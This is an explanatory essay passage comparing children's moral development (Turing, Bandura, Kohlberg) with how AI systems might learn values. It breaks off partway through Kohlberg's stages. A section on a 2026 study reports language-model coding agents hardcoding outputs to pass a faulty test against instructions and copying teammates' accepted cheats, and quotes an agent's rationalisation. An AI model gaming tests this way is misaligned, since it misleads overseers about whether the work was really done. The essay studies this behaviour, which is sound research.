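# Children's moral development as a model for machines that learn values

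## Children as a model for machines that learn right and wrong

Researchers in machine ethics try to build artificial moral agents, which are computers and robots that take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. There are broadly two approaches. In the top-down approach, designers write moral principles into the machine, which then applies them. In the bottom-up approach, the machine acquires moral behaviour or values through learning or simulated evolution, without rules given in advance.

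Children are a precedent for the bottom-up approach, since they learn right from wrong without being given a complete set of rules. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) observe in *Moral Development* that infants hit, bite and kick their caregivers but typically grow into children who condemn most violence. Developmental psychologists have several competing theories of how this happens, and machine ethicists have borrowed from them. It is less clear how much of this borrowing is justified, because an infant and an untrained computer program have very little in common.

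### Turing's child machine

The comparison between children and learning machines is older than machine ethics. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, wanted to build a machine that could pass the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the program by hand, if none of their work was wasted, but he wanted a quicker method. He therefore considered how an adult mind develops and named three sources: its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that wouldn't be called education. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

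Turing guessed that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, a program to imitate it would be easy to write, and most of the work would be in teaching it, which he expected to take about as much effort as teaching a human child. He did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure in place of hereditary material and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. The process would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

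Part of the teaching would use reward and punishment. Turing defined a punishment signal as one that makes the events shortly before it unlikely to happen again, and a reward signal as one that makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur. Neither definition requires the machine to feel anything.

Turing thought rewards and punishments could be "at best" a part of teaching. If the teacher has no other way of reaching the pupil, each reward or punishment can answer at most one yes-or-no question. Twenty of them can pick out one possibility from about a million (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576), but there are far more sentences than that a person might need to learn. Turing imagined a child who would end up very sore from learning "Casabianca", a poem that schoolchildren used to recite, by guessing at the text and taking a blow for every wrong guess.

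So the machine also needed other channels, which Turing called "unemotional", to carry orders in some language. The teacher could use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey these orders, and would then need to reward and punish it far less often. Turing also considered building in a complete system of logic from the start. In his example, the teacher tells the machine to do its homework, and the machine stores as a well-established fact that the teacher said so. It already has another such fact, that everything the teacher says is true. From the two it derives the order itself as well established, and it is built to carry out any order of that kind automatically.

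Turing's homework example describes obedience. Psychologists use the term internalisation for the change in which a child who followed a standard because others enforced it comes to hold it as their own. Nothing in the example would bring about that change. Turing had no reason to be concerned with this, because he was trying to produce intelligence and wasn't offering a theory of moral education.

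Turing had already tried out the reward-and-punishment part. Proudfoot's *Child machines* describes his 1948 design, a machine that starts with an incomplete program and fills the gaps with tentative lines of code. A "pain" input cancels the tentative lines and a "pleasure" input makes them permanent. Turing had no suitable computer, so he used what he called a paper machine, a person following a set of rules with paper, pencil and rubber. The results disappointed him. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching, and he admitted that his method, which included leaving the pain signal on continuously while the machine ran, was not much like teaching a child. Others soon did better with smaller goals. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger wrote a program that simulated a small child on a shopping trip. It learned which shops stocked which goods, and went straight to the right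 shop when it later had to find an item.

Two of Turing's remarks about learning machines matter more for values than they did for the imitation game. The first is that the teacher "will often be very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside the pupil, even when the teacher can partly predict its behaviour. The second is that learned processes never give a completely certain result, because if they did, the machine could not unlearn them. If a machine has learned not to lie, its plasticity (the degree to which experience can still change its values) allows a teacher to correct it but also allows later experience to spoil the teacher's work.

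### From intelligence to morality

About half a century passed before anyone developed the idea into a programme for morality. The main figures were the philosopher Colin Allen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach, together with the consultant Iva Smit. In *Artificial Morality*, they sorted the available strategies into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ones. They set the field the modest goal of designing agents that act *as if* they were moral agents, so that they could work on the engineering without first settling whether a machine can have a mind.

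Wallach (2007) states the distinction most fully, in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*. In a top-down machine, a comprehensive ethical theory determines how the whole system evaluates a course of action. The theory might be the golden rule, utilitarianism (roughly, do whatever produces the most welfare overall), or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. A bottom-up designer creates an environment in which the agent explores courses of action, learns, and is rewarded for praiseworthy behaviour. Any goal is more like an ideal that the system has yet to discover. Like most parents, a bottom-up designer only has to recognise what is right when it happens, whereas a top-down designer must be able to state it.

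Much of the appeal of the bottom-up route comes from problems with the top-down one. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) complained that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions or fail to recommend any. Some principles also demand impossible calculations, since the consequences of an action have no natural end. They supposed that psychologists would instead look at how children develop a sense of morality, and wrote that a developmental approach "might be the most practicable route to machine ethics". But they added that child-rearing does not reliably produce moral human beings, which raises the question of how reliable it would be for machines.

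Wallach and Allen expanded this into a book, *Moral Machines* (2009). In a passage reproduced in Skills4Good's *Teaching Morality to AI Machines*, they say of bottom-up methods that "childhood development provides one model". *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?* (Boyles, 2024) recounts their suggestion that a bottom-up machine might have to go through an education like a child's. They also warned that such a machine is risky to release because it has no safeguards set in advance. They preferred combining top-down and bottom-up methods, and in a chapter of the book, *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009), they turned to Aristotle's virtues, such as courage or generosity. A designer can describe a virtue explicitly, which is top-down, but a person seems to acquire one only by practice, which is bottom-up.

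Allen was still defending the mixture more than a decade later. In Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, a recorded conversation with Wallach, he described Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI that had learned to make moral judgments from people's judgments of everyday situations. Users soon found that it labeled mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, and genocide as acceptable if it was described as saving enough people. Allen blamed the designers for relying on bottom-up learning alone. Delphi's errors illustrate how a machine can match human judgments on the cases it has seen and still respond to the wrong features of a new one. But Delphi is only one early system, so its errors don't show that learning must fail.

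Boyles himself has a more sweeping objection, based on David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Boyles says that a bottom-up machine gathers facts from its surroundings, so its apparent moral judgments have no proper grounding. This argument seems to prove too much, since children also learn from what goes on around them, and few people conclude that a ten-year-old who calls bullying wrong has made no moral judgment. Boyles could answer that the child brings something to the facts that the machine lacks, such as sympathy, but then his objection would rest on that lack rather than on Hume's rule about inference.

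Wallach raised similar worries in 2007. He thought learning and simulated evolution were slow, even on fast computers, and he could not see what goal to set for a system that evolves its own morality, or what "survival of the most moral" would mean as an instruction to a programmer. In a shorter article, Wallach (2007) added that theories of children's moral development are useful only if engineers already have a machine "able to progress developmentally". He also doubted that people and computers start from the same place. Human beings' higher faculties emerged from their biochemical, instinctual and emotional nature, while computers, he wrote, are essentially logical platforms.

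The first condition looks less demanding now that machines learn a great deal. But that doesn't settle whether they *develop*, in the sense of passing through one way of thinking on the way to a better one. The point about emotion is harder to dismiss. Wallach saw that a lack of emotion could also be an advantage, because a machine without feelings would have no greed unless somebody programmed it in or it evolved. But if children become moral partly because other people's distress upsets them, a machine that gets the same lessons without being upset may learn something different.

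### Four accounts of how children come by their values

Whether that is true depends on which psychological theory is right. Dahl and Srinivasan divide the field into nativist, socialization and constructivist theories, and they count the well-known stage theories as an early form of constructivism. Wallach drew on the stage theories in particular, so they need separate discussion. Dahl and Srinivasan do not discuss machines, so the consequences for machines are inferences from the theories.

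Stage theorists hold that children reason about right and wrong in distinct ways that come in a fixed order. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget published his account in 1932, and the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg later built a longer scheme of six stages. Both supposed that young children go through a period when they confuse morality with convention, so that hitting someone and breaking a local custom seem wrong in the same way. Later researchers disputed this. A sequence of stages appeals to engineers because they could use it to teach a machine easier moral problems before harder ones and to measure its progress. Both uses depend on the sequence being real, and measuring progress also depends on the machine's answers coming from the reasoning they seem to express.

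On the social learning view, parents and other adults lead children to adopt the values of their culture. Children also learn a great deal by watching others, an idea Albert Bandura made famous. A machine built on this view would need good examples more than good rules. Its designers would have to worry about everyone the machine observes, including people who misbehave and go unpunished. Dahl and Srinivasan note that proponents of this view have not usually tried to explain why new generations sometimes reject the morality of older ones. A machine that only absorbed the values around it would have learned to accept slavery in a society that practiced it.

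Constructivists think children work morality out for themselves from their dealings with other people, as when toddlers grab things, have things grabbed from them, protest and negotiate. The best evidence is that children of three and four typically say hitting would be wrong even if there were no rule against it, or if adults allowed it, and explain that hitting hurts. Neither obedience nor copying what adults allow can explain that answer. If constructivists are right, a machine would have to learn by interacting with others who can object to what it does, and a large set of correct verdicts would be a poor substitute. Its designers would also have to accept that it may come to disagree with them, as children do.

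Nativists hold that part of morality is inborn, having evolved because it helped people cooperate in large groups, and that culture then elaborates on it. They rely heavily on studies of infants, some of which other laboratories have had trouble repeating. If they are right, a child's mind is not as blank as the notebook Turing compared it to, and a machine given only a child's upbringing will not turn out like a child. Designers would have to add the inborn part themselves. In Turing's scheme, they could put it in the child machine's initial state, which the experimenter keeps revising, but he hoped that this state would need to contain very little.

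Hardly anyone now defends a pure version of any of these theories. Nativists leave room for culture, and today's socialization theorists are not trying to refute nativism. The question for machines is how much each factor contributes to moral development, because engineers can imitate some factors far more easily than others.

### How machines learn

Reinforcement learning is a modern descendant of Turing's pleasure and pain signals. A system tries actions, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function. Designers may write it by hand or have another program learn it from people's judgments.

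Take a simple robot that has a biscuit and a playmate, and can either share the biscuit or keep it. The designer's reward function gives 1 for sharing and 0 for keeping. The robot's program stores an estimate of how well each action pays, and both estimates start at 0. After each attempt the program moves the estimate for that action a tenth of the way towards the score it received:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (score − old estimate)

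The robot's estimate for sharing is 0.1 after it shares once, 0.19 after the second time, and 0.271 after the third. The estimate for keeping stays at 0. If the program usually picks the action with the higher estimate, and occasionally tries the other one to check whether it is better, the robot will soon share nearly every time.

A robot that scores 1 for giving a biscuit to a playmate may not have learned generosity. If the score comes from a camera that checks whether the biscuit has left the robot's hand, dropping the biscuit on the floor also scores 1. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the system's designers did not intend. A parent who praises sharing runs a similar risk, but a child usually has some idea of what the praise is for.

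Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, in several stages. In pretraining, they show the program vast amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Given "Maya had two biscuits and Tom had none, so she", the program assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the text continues with "gave", the adjustment makes "gave" a little more probable in similar contexts. Midtraining is the last part of this prediction training and uses text that the developers have selected. In post-training, they turn the predictor into an assistant, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning. For instance, people may compare pairs of answers while a second program learns to predict which answer they prefer. Its predictions then serve as the reward function.

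In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) describe a continuum from imposed to inferred morality. They place learning from human feedback at the inferred, fully bottom-up end, along with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. They thought too few approaches fell in the middle of the range, where designers combine stated principles with learning. Allen and Wallach had been saying much the same for years.

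One could loosely match the phases to Turing's three sources of an adult mind. The untrained network would be the initial state, pretraining the experience that nobody designed as a lesson, and post-training the education. The match is loose because a child gets lessons and other experience together from the beginning, whereas a language model has usually been trained on most of its text before anyone starts teaching it how to behave.

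### Three uses of the comparison

Writers who discuss children as a model for machines that learn right and wrong make different claims, and a fact about children can refute one without affecting another.

Many proposals use the child as inspiration. Turing took from childhood the idea that teaching a mind may be easier than writing one, but he did not try to reproduce the rest of childhood. His machine would have no legs and might have no eyes. Kaas refers to upbringing in the title of *Raising Ethical Machines* and argues for reinforcement learning as a way around the limits of top-down rules. Such arguments do not depend on any theory of child development being true, because a machine could learn to behave well even if no child ever learned that way.

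Others treat the child as a design to copy. Balkenius, Canamero and colleagues propose robots whose moral principles develop through experience with their surroundings, people and other robots. They also want the robots' morality to rest on internal values that arise from their bodies, and to be sensitive to social emotions. Proudfoot describes Diego-san, a robot toddler whose builders gave it a compliant, infant-like body because they believe such a body is crucial to how intelligence develops. Copying children requires an accurate account of how they develop. If children do not pass through Kohlberg's stages, a machine built to pass through them does not copy their development. Wallach's doubts about emotion and instinct are most serious for this approach, because the machine must also have whatever children's moral development depends on.

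The most ambitious use of the comparison with children is as evidence that learned values can turn out well. The argument is that nobody can write down everything a decent person knows about how to treat others, yet ordinary families bring up decent people all the time, so learning must be able to do what rule-writing cannot. This is hard to dispute as proof that some learner can acquire good values. Applying it to machines requires the further assumption that children's decency comes mostly from learning, not from inborn equipment that machines lack. It also requires accepting the success rate of human upbringing, and Allen and colleagues were not sure that anyone should. A society can live with some badly brought-up people because most of their neighbours turned out differently, but machines may not have such neighbours. Wallach noted as an advantage that engineers could give one system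 a moral education and then copy its software instead of educating the others, but if that one education goes wrong, every copy has the same fault.

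## Copying others: Bandura's experiments and AI agents that learn to cheat

According to social learning theory, children adopt the values of the people around them. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in the 1960s in which Albert Bandura and his colleagues tested what children learn by watching someone else when nobody rewards them for copying. More than sixty years later, a researcher ran similar experiments on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) that could see one another's work.

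### Adults who judged the opposite way

Bandura's experiment on moral judgment used pairs of stories that Piaget had told to Swiss children. In one pair, John comes in to dinner and opens a door, not knowing that there is a tray of fifteen cups behind it, and all fifteen break. Henry climbs on a chair to take some jam while his mother is out, and knocks over one cup. Utech (1971) recounts in *The Effects of Three Kinds of Influence upon the Moral Judgments* that when asked which boy was naughtier, children up to about eight tended to pick John, because he did more damage. Older children tended to pick Henry, because he meant to do something he shouldn't. Piaget thought that children learn to consider intentions by dealing with other children as equals. He didn't think adults helped much, because they forbid small children to touch fragile things whatever the child intends, which encourages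 the child to judge by damage.

Bandura and McDonald (1963) suspected that a child could pick up either way of judging from an adult's example. They gave children twelve stories of this kind and chose 84 who leaned clearly one way: 48 who judged by intention and 36 who judged by damage. Each child then heard a new set of stories under one of three conditions, which Gutkin (1970) describes in *The Effect of Systematic Story Changes on Intentionality in Children's Moral Judgments*:

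- A woman and the child took turns to judge. The woman always judged in the way the child usually did not, and explained her answer. The experimenter praised her every time, and also praised the child for any judgment that went against the child's own habit.
- The woman and the child took turns as before, but the experimenter praised only the woman.
- There was no woman. The experimenter simply praised the child for any judgment that went against habit.

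Straight afterwards, a different experimenter took the child to another room and read them a third set of stories, with no model present.

The children who had heard the woman moved towards her way of judging and kept to it in the other room. Adding praise from the experimenter made no difference, and children who got praise without a model did not change significantly. The children who had judged by intention moved towards judging by damage about as far as the others moved in the opposite direction. This was hard to reconcile with Piaget's account, which would not lead anyone to expect a child to go backwards.

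Praise can still change a child's moral judgments, but an experimenter can only praise an answer that the child gives, and these children had given the unaccustomed answer only about a fifth of the time to begin with. In *The Effects of Verbal Reinforcement Combinations on Children's Moral Judgments*, Tamase changed first graders' judgments with words alone, by saying "Right" when they judged by intention, "Wrong" when they judged by damage, or both. A child who hears "Wrong" can infer the right answer when there are only two boys to choose between. Turing had complained that a reward or punishment can answer at most one yes-or-no question, but a story like this requires only one. The model's advantage should be larger where there are many possible answers, because a model shows the learner which one to give.

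In Bandura and McDonald's experiment, the woman gave a verdict and a reason and was praised for it, all at once, so the design couldn't show which of these influenced the children. Dworkin (1968), whose experiment Utech describes, tested them separately with girls who judged by damage. The girls changed most when the model explained why intentions mattered, and the change was still there three weeks later. Utech then ran a larger version with a hundred boys and girls between six and ten, half of whom tended to judge by damage and half by intention, and also tested them after three weeks. Hearing the experimenter approve of the model never added to the effect. Hearing the model's explanation increased the change in children who were moving towards judging by intention, but not in those moving towards judging by damage.

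### Reasons or only answers

Utech's last result bears on a dispute that began two years earlier, when Cowan, Langer and colleagues (1969) argued that Bandura and McDonald had misread Piaget, who never claimed that children switch cleanly from one way of judging to the other at a certain age. They also objected that many of the children were already in transition, that the final test came immediately, and that Bandura and McDonald had counted only which boy the child named, not the child's reasons. A child could have learned to name the boy the woman would have named without coming to think that intentions matter.

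Cowan and colleagues repeated the experiment. They included children who strongly favored one kind of judgment, retested some of the children after two weeks, and scored explanations as well as verdicts. The results largely supported Bandura and McDonald. The children's explanations changed along with their verdicts, and the changes were still present after two weeks and carried over to stories of a somewhat different type.

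But after two weeks, the children who had learned to explain their verdicts by intention were giving even more such explanations, while those who had learned to explain them by damage were drifting back to their old ones. The second group had also applied the lesson less well to the new type of story. Cowan and colleagues concluded that imitation alone could not account for this, and that a change is easier to keep if the child was already developing in that direction. Bandura (1969) replied that modelling had affected both verdicts and reasons, in both directions and at both test dates.

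Both sides had a point, but I think Cowan's group had the stronger case about reasoning. A child's changed explanation is weak evidence of changed reasoning when the model has just supplied that explanation. The child's responses to a new kind of story, or after a delay, are much better evidence, and the two directions produced different results on those tests.

Gutkin's own experiment gives another reason to be careful. He asked sixty fourth-graders, who were old enough to judge by intention, about stories in which both children meant well, or both meant badly, and only the damage differed. They judged by intention significantly less often than on the other stories. A child can answer Piaget's original stories correctly by picking the character with the bad motive, without holding the general principle that motives are what count.

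Cowan pointed out that adults don't usually judge an act by the damage it does, so young children can hardly be learning to do so by copying them. Bandura answered that parents may well judge very young children by damage, and take more account of intentions as the children grow up. Gutkin thought this was worth investigating. He also made the more basic point that Bandura and McDonald had shown one way moral judgments *can* change, but had not shown that children ordinarily acquire them that way.

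### The Bobo doll

Bandura's best-known experiments studied children's behavior rather than their moral judgment. Texas Wesleyan University's *The Bobo Doll Studies & Media Violence* describes the first, which Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross published in 1961. A child sat in one corner of a room with potato prints and stickers. An adult in the opposite corner had construction toys, a mallet and a five-foot inflatable doll called Bobo. Some children saw the adult play quietly and ignore the doll. Others saw the adult sit on it, punch it, hit it with the mallet and kick it, saying things like "Pow!" A control group saw no adult. The experimenters then frustrated each child by taking away attractive toys, and watched through a one-way mirror as the child played for twenty minutes in a room with another Bobo doll.

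Although nobody had rewarded them for it, the children who had watched the attack copied physical aggression roughly twenty times as much as those who had watched the quiet adult.

In 1965 Bandura showed children a film of an adult attacking the doll and varied what happened to the attacker afterwards. In one version a second adult called the attacker a "strong champion" and gave them sweets and soft drinks. In another the second adult scolded the attacker for bullying and spanked them with a rolled-up magazine. In a third the attacker was neither rewarded nor punished. Children who saw the punishment copied less of the attack than those who saw the reward.

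Then Bandura offered the children a reward for showing him what the adult in the film had done. According to Macmillan's textbook account, virtually all of them could, whichever version they had seen. The children who had seen the punishment had learned the attack as well as the others, but hadn't performed it. *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, reports Bandura's conclusion that reward is an incentive to display a behaviour but isn't needed to acquire it.

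A common objection is that a Bobo doll is made for hitting, so a child who hits one has done nothing wrong. The narrator of Macmillan's film of the experiment, *Bandura's Bobo Doll*, replies that researchers have to measure the learning of aggression on simulated targets, just as nobody tests a bombardier by having him bomb San Francisco. That is a good answer if the question is whether children learned the acts, but a weaker one if the question is whether they became more willing to hurt someone, since training a bombardier doesn't make him willing to bomb San Francisco.

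The difference between learning a behaviour and performing it is also relevant to machines, although Bandura did not apply it to them. A language model's pretraining text contains many descriptions of fraud, cruelty and deceit, and in many of them the wrongdoer suffers for it. If the model resembles the children Bandura studied, those endings might make it less inclined to produce the behaviour without preventing it from learning how. A developer who tests the finished assistant and sees no misconduct has measured only its performance under the conditions of the test. Bandura offered the children sweets to find out what else they had learned, and a test of a machine would need something similar.

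### From watching others to restraining oneself

Bandura built these results into what he later called social cognitive theory, which divides observational learning into four processes. The learner has to pay *attention* to what the model does and *retain* it in memory. The learner also has to be capable of *reproduction*, since a toddler who watches a gymnast closely still can't do a somersault. The fourth process is *motivation*, which depends partly on what happened to the model. In an example from Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning*, four-year-old Ellie sees her older sister scolded for playing with their mother's makeup and decides not to try it herself.

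If that were all, Ellie would have no reason to leave the makeup alone once she was sure of not getting caught. Bandura needed an account of internalisation, and by 1991 he had one with three parts. People monitor their own conduct, judge it against their personal standards and the circumstances, and react to the judgment with feelings such as self-respect or guilt. Because they can anticipate the guilt, it can stop them before they act. Bandura called these reactions self-sanctions and thought they were more intense in moral matters than in achievement.

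Self-sanctions don't operate all the time, however. Bandura wanted to explain how people with perfectly ordinary moral standards manage to do harm and go on thinking well of themselves. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, describe people as selectively disengaging their self-sanctions from harmful conduct. Bandura distinguished eight ways of doing this. A student who cheats in an exam could use any of them:

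- *Moral justification*: my family depends on my scholarship.
- *Euphemistic labelling*: we were only comparing notes.
- *Advantageous comparison*: other people buy whole essays.
- *Displacement of responsibility*: the teacher as good as told us to.
- *Diffusion of responsibility*: the whole class did it.
- *Disregarding or distorting the consequences*: nobody gets hurt.
- *Dehumanisation*: the examiners are just robots.
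- *Attribution of blame*: it serves them right for setting an unfair exam.

The student in this example still believes that cheating is wrong. Otherwise, the student would feel no guilt and would not need the excuses.

### Moral exemplars for machines

If children can learn morality by observing other people, machines might learn it by observing very good people. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) proposes this, drawing on Aristotle rather than Bandura. Aristotle held that practical wisdom comes from experience of particular situations and that the young therefore lack it. Berberich and Diepold infer that nobody can program it into a machine, so the machine has to learn it, partly by acting and reflecting on the results and partly by observing moral exemplars, people of outstanding character.

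In Berberich and Diepold's method, the machine first infers a reward function by applying inverse reinforcement learning to a record of what the exemplar did. It then trains itself by ordinary reinforcement learning to score well on that function. No designer has to write down what goodness consists of, and Berberich and Diepold expect this to reduce reward hacking.

Getting enough examples is difficult. Berberich and Diepold consider the lives of saints, Plutarch's biographies and religious scriptures, and suggest that each culture could choose its exemplars democratically. But they concede that these records are too few and describe situations too unlike modern ones. They instead propose asking large numbers of ordinary people to act out their responses to a standard set of situations. Ordinary people aren't exemplars, but Berberich and Diepold expect them to behave better than usual because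 they would know they were being recorded.

That last expectation is plausible, but the machine would then be learning from how people behave under observation. Bandura and McDonald's experiment raises a more serious worry. The children followed a woman who had little authority beyond being an adult and having the experimenter's approval, and they adopted her way of judging about as readily when it was the cruder one as when it was the better one. If machines are like that, training them on exemplars works only while those exemplars are the ones they see. Designers can choose what goes into a training set, but they have much less control over what a machine encounters later, when it works alongside other people and machines.

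### Agents that saw a teammate cheat

Vaid (2026) studied that situation in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and some later ones repeated the main tests on other models.

Each agent got a programming problem and a file of tests for checking its code. One test was wrong. Suppose the task is to write a program that adds two numbers, and one of the tests expects 2 and 2 to make 5. Correct code will fail that test, so the agent can pass it only by cheating, for example by adding a line that returns 5 whenever the inputs are 2 and 2. The instructions explicitly forbade this. They allowed the agent to be honest instead, by writing "ABORT" and explaining why it could not complete the task.

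Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where they could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labeled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Because the tests were faulty, cheats were labeled "accepted" and correct code was labeled "rejected".

In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated even though the record was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams after he removed it from their instructions.

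In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One example was generally enough, and in a separate experiment a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid is cautious about this result because another research group had found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did.

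To test whether agents would copy a cheat that had been caught, Vaid showed them the same cheat with different labels. They copied it much more often when it was labelled "accepted", but most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected". Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. He also replaced the automatic label with the verdict of an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 cheat out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat.

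The largest experiment involved 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and this time nothing had an "accepted" label. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted correct code. After one round, 11% of the other agents were cheating, and three rounds later 30% were. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of the other agents were cheating after the same number of rounds, instead of 30%.

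Schoolchildren also seem to cheat more in some groups than in others. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave American children opportunities to cheat. Encyclopedia.com's article on moral development reports that cheating was common in some classrooms and rare in seemingly similar ones in the same school. What children said about right and wrong had little connection with whether they cheated. But Hartshorne and May could not tell whether the children in the dishonest classrooms had picked up the habit from one another. Vaid could tell whether agents copied cheating because he decided which ones would see it.

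### Observational learning or imitation of text

Vaid compares the agents with adults, who break rules more readily when they see others break them and get away with it. He doesn't discuss Bandura or children, so the comparison with Bandura's experiments has to be judged separately.

The comparison with Bandura's experiments has a good deal of support. Nobody rewarded the agents for copying, and what happened to the teammate made a large difference, much as what happened to the adult in the film did for the children who watched it. Vaid offers two explanations of his results, which correspond fairly well to Bandura's distinction between learning a behavior and performing it. The agents may have learned a method from the record, since every correct solution had failed and the recorded code had passed. Or the agents may have taken the "accepted" label to mean that cheating was allowed.

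The evidence suggests that both played a part. Permission must matter, because the agents copied the same code much more often with one label than with another, and because 30 of the 68 lone agents cheated when given only a sentence about acceptance and no example to copy. Those agents already knew how to cheat. Bandura had a separate term, disinhibition, for cases like this, in which a model doesn't teach the observer anything new but weakens a restraint on something the observer can already do. But permission can't explain all of the copying, since many agents copied cheats that they could see had been rejected.

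The comparison is weaker when it comes to retention. The children in Bandura and McDonald's study kept their new way of judging in another room with another experimenter, and those in Utech's kept it for three weeks. Vaid's experiments left the models' internal numbers unchanged, so an agent "remembered" the cheat only in the sense that the text was still in front of it. Within one conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat on their first problem cheated on a second one 70% of the time, even though the record for the second was empty. Agents whose first record had also been empty did so 32% of the time. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The fresh agent then cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had not.

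A sceptic could say that the agents learned nothing. Language models are first trained to predict text, and a model given a file full of accepted cheats will tend to produce another. The effect of the labels doesn't refute this, because people repeat what got accepted more often than what got rejected, and a good predictor would reproduce that pattern. Neither does the fact that agents copied cheats written by other agents far more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 out of 84, compared with 11 out of 84). That could be because the style was familiar to them, but children in the 1961 experiment were also more likely to imitate an adult of their own sex.

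If observational learning has to leave a lasting change in the learner, the sceptic is probably right about these experiments. A developer could easily test whether models can also learn in this lasting way by training a model on records of accepted cheats, taking the records away, and giving it a new faulty test. Vaid leaves open what would happen. The answer matters in practice because developers may well train future models on the work of present ones.

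### What self-sanction would be in a machine

Bandura's theory also raises the question of why the agents followed a bad example so readily. On his account, a child who has internalised a standard can weigh that standard against what the group does. What would a machine need in order to do the same?

The machine would have to check what it was about to do against a standard, and a failed check would have to be able to stop it. This part is not hard to build. Berberich and Diepold suggest that a machine could review its own past actions and treat self-criticism as a negative reward. The designers would have arranged for that reward, but that alone doesn't make it an outside reward, because on Bandura's account children's standards also come from outside at first.

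The harder requirement is to keep to the standard when everyone else approves of breaking it. Vaid's AI reviewer applied the right standard almost perfectly, but to somebody else's work. The agents doing the work had the rule in their instructions, and most of those working alone obeyed it, but with most models, agents broke it once the record indicated that cheating was acceptable. They often gave this as their reason in their written reasoning: "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". From a student, that would be displacement of responsibility, but it is less clear what it is in an agent. A student makes excuses because guilt is unpleasant, whereas an agent that feels no guilt has no such motive and may only be producing the sort of sentence that people write in such circumstances. As Vaid points out, a model's written reasoning can also leave out what caused its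 behaviour.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved as a machine with self-sanctions would, but a machine that simply gave the written instructions more weight than the record would have behaved the same way. To tell the two apart, researchers could delete the rule against cheating from the instructions, or have the person in charge approve of the cheat, and see whether the model still reported the faulty test. Psychologists use a similar method when they ask three-year-olds whether hitting would be all right if the teacher allowed it.

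Whether or not machines can have self-sanctions, Bandura did not think these were enough for people. In *Selective moral disengagement in the exercise of moral agency*, Bandura (2002) argued that there are so many ways to disengage that a civilised society also needs safeguards in its institutions. Vaid suggests similar safeguards for teams of agents, in which a system accepts work only after it passes hidden tests and honest agents can get an acceptance reversed. Warnings also need to come early. Among agents that read an honest teammate's warning, 20% went on to cheat when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

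## Moral stages: Kohlberg's scheme as a plan for machines and a test of them

Kohlberg thought that moral reasoning develops in a fixed order, and he spent about thirty years collecting evidence for this. Bandura and McDonald's experiment is hard to reconcile with his view, because the children in it moved backwards about as far as forwards. AI researchers have since used Kohlberg's order as a plan for teaching machines not yet built and as a test for existing language models.

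### From marbles to stolen medicine

Piaget played marbles with Swiss boys and asked them where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. Younger boys thought the rules came from grown-ups or God and that changing them would be wrong, though they often broke them without noticing. Older boys saw the rules as an agreement that the players could change if everyone consented. Piaget thought children's moral judgments changed in much the same way, from deference towards adults to cooperation among equals.

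According to Crain's *Theories of Development* (1985), Piaget found that the main changes in moral thinking happen between the ages of ten and twelve. Children's general reasoning keeps developing until at least sixteen, so Kohlberg interviewed adolescents as well as children. His original sample was 72 boys from Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16. In his best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist has discovered a cure that he sells for ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price. The druggist won't lower it or let him pay later, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

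Kohlberg sorted the answers into six stages, two at each of three levels. These are invented answers of the kind he had in mind:

- *Preconventional, stage 1 (avoiding punishment)*: No, because he'll go to jail.
- *Preconventional, stage 2 (self-interest and exchange)*: Yes, if he wants to keep his wife. She would do it for him.
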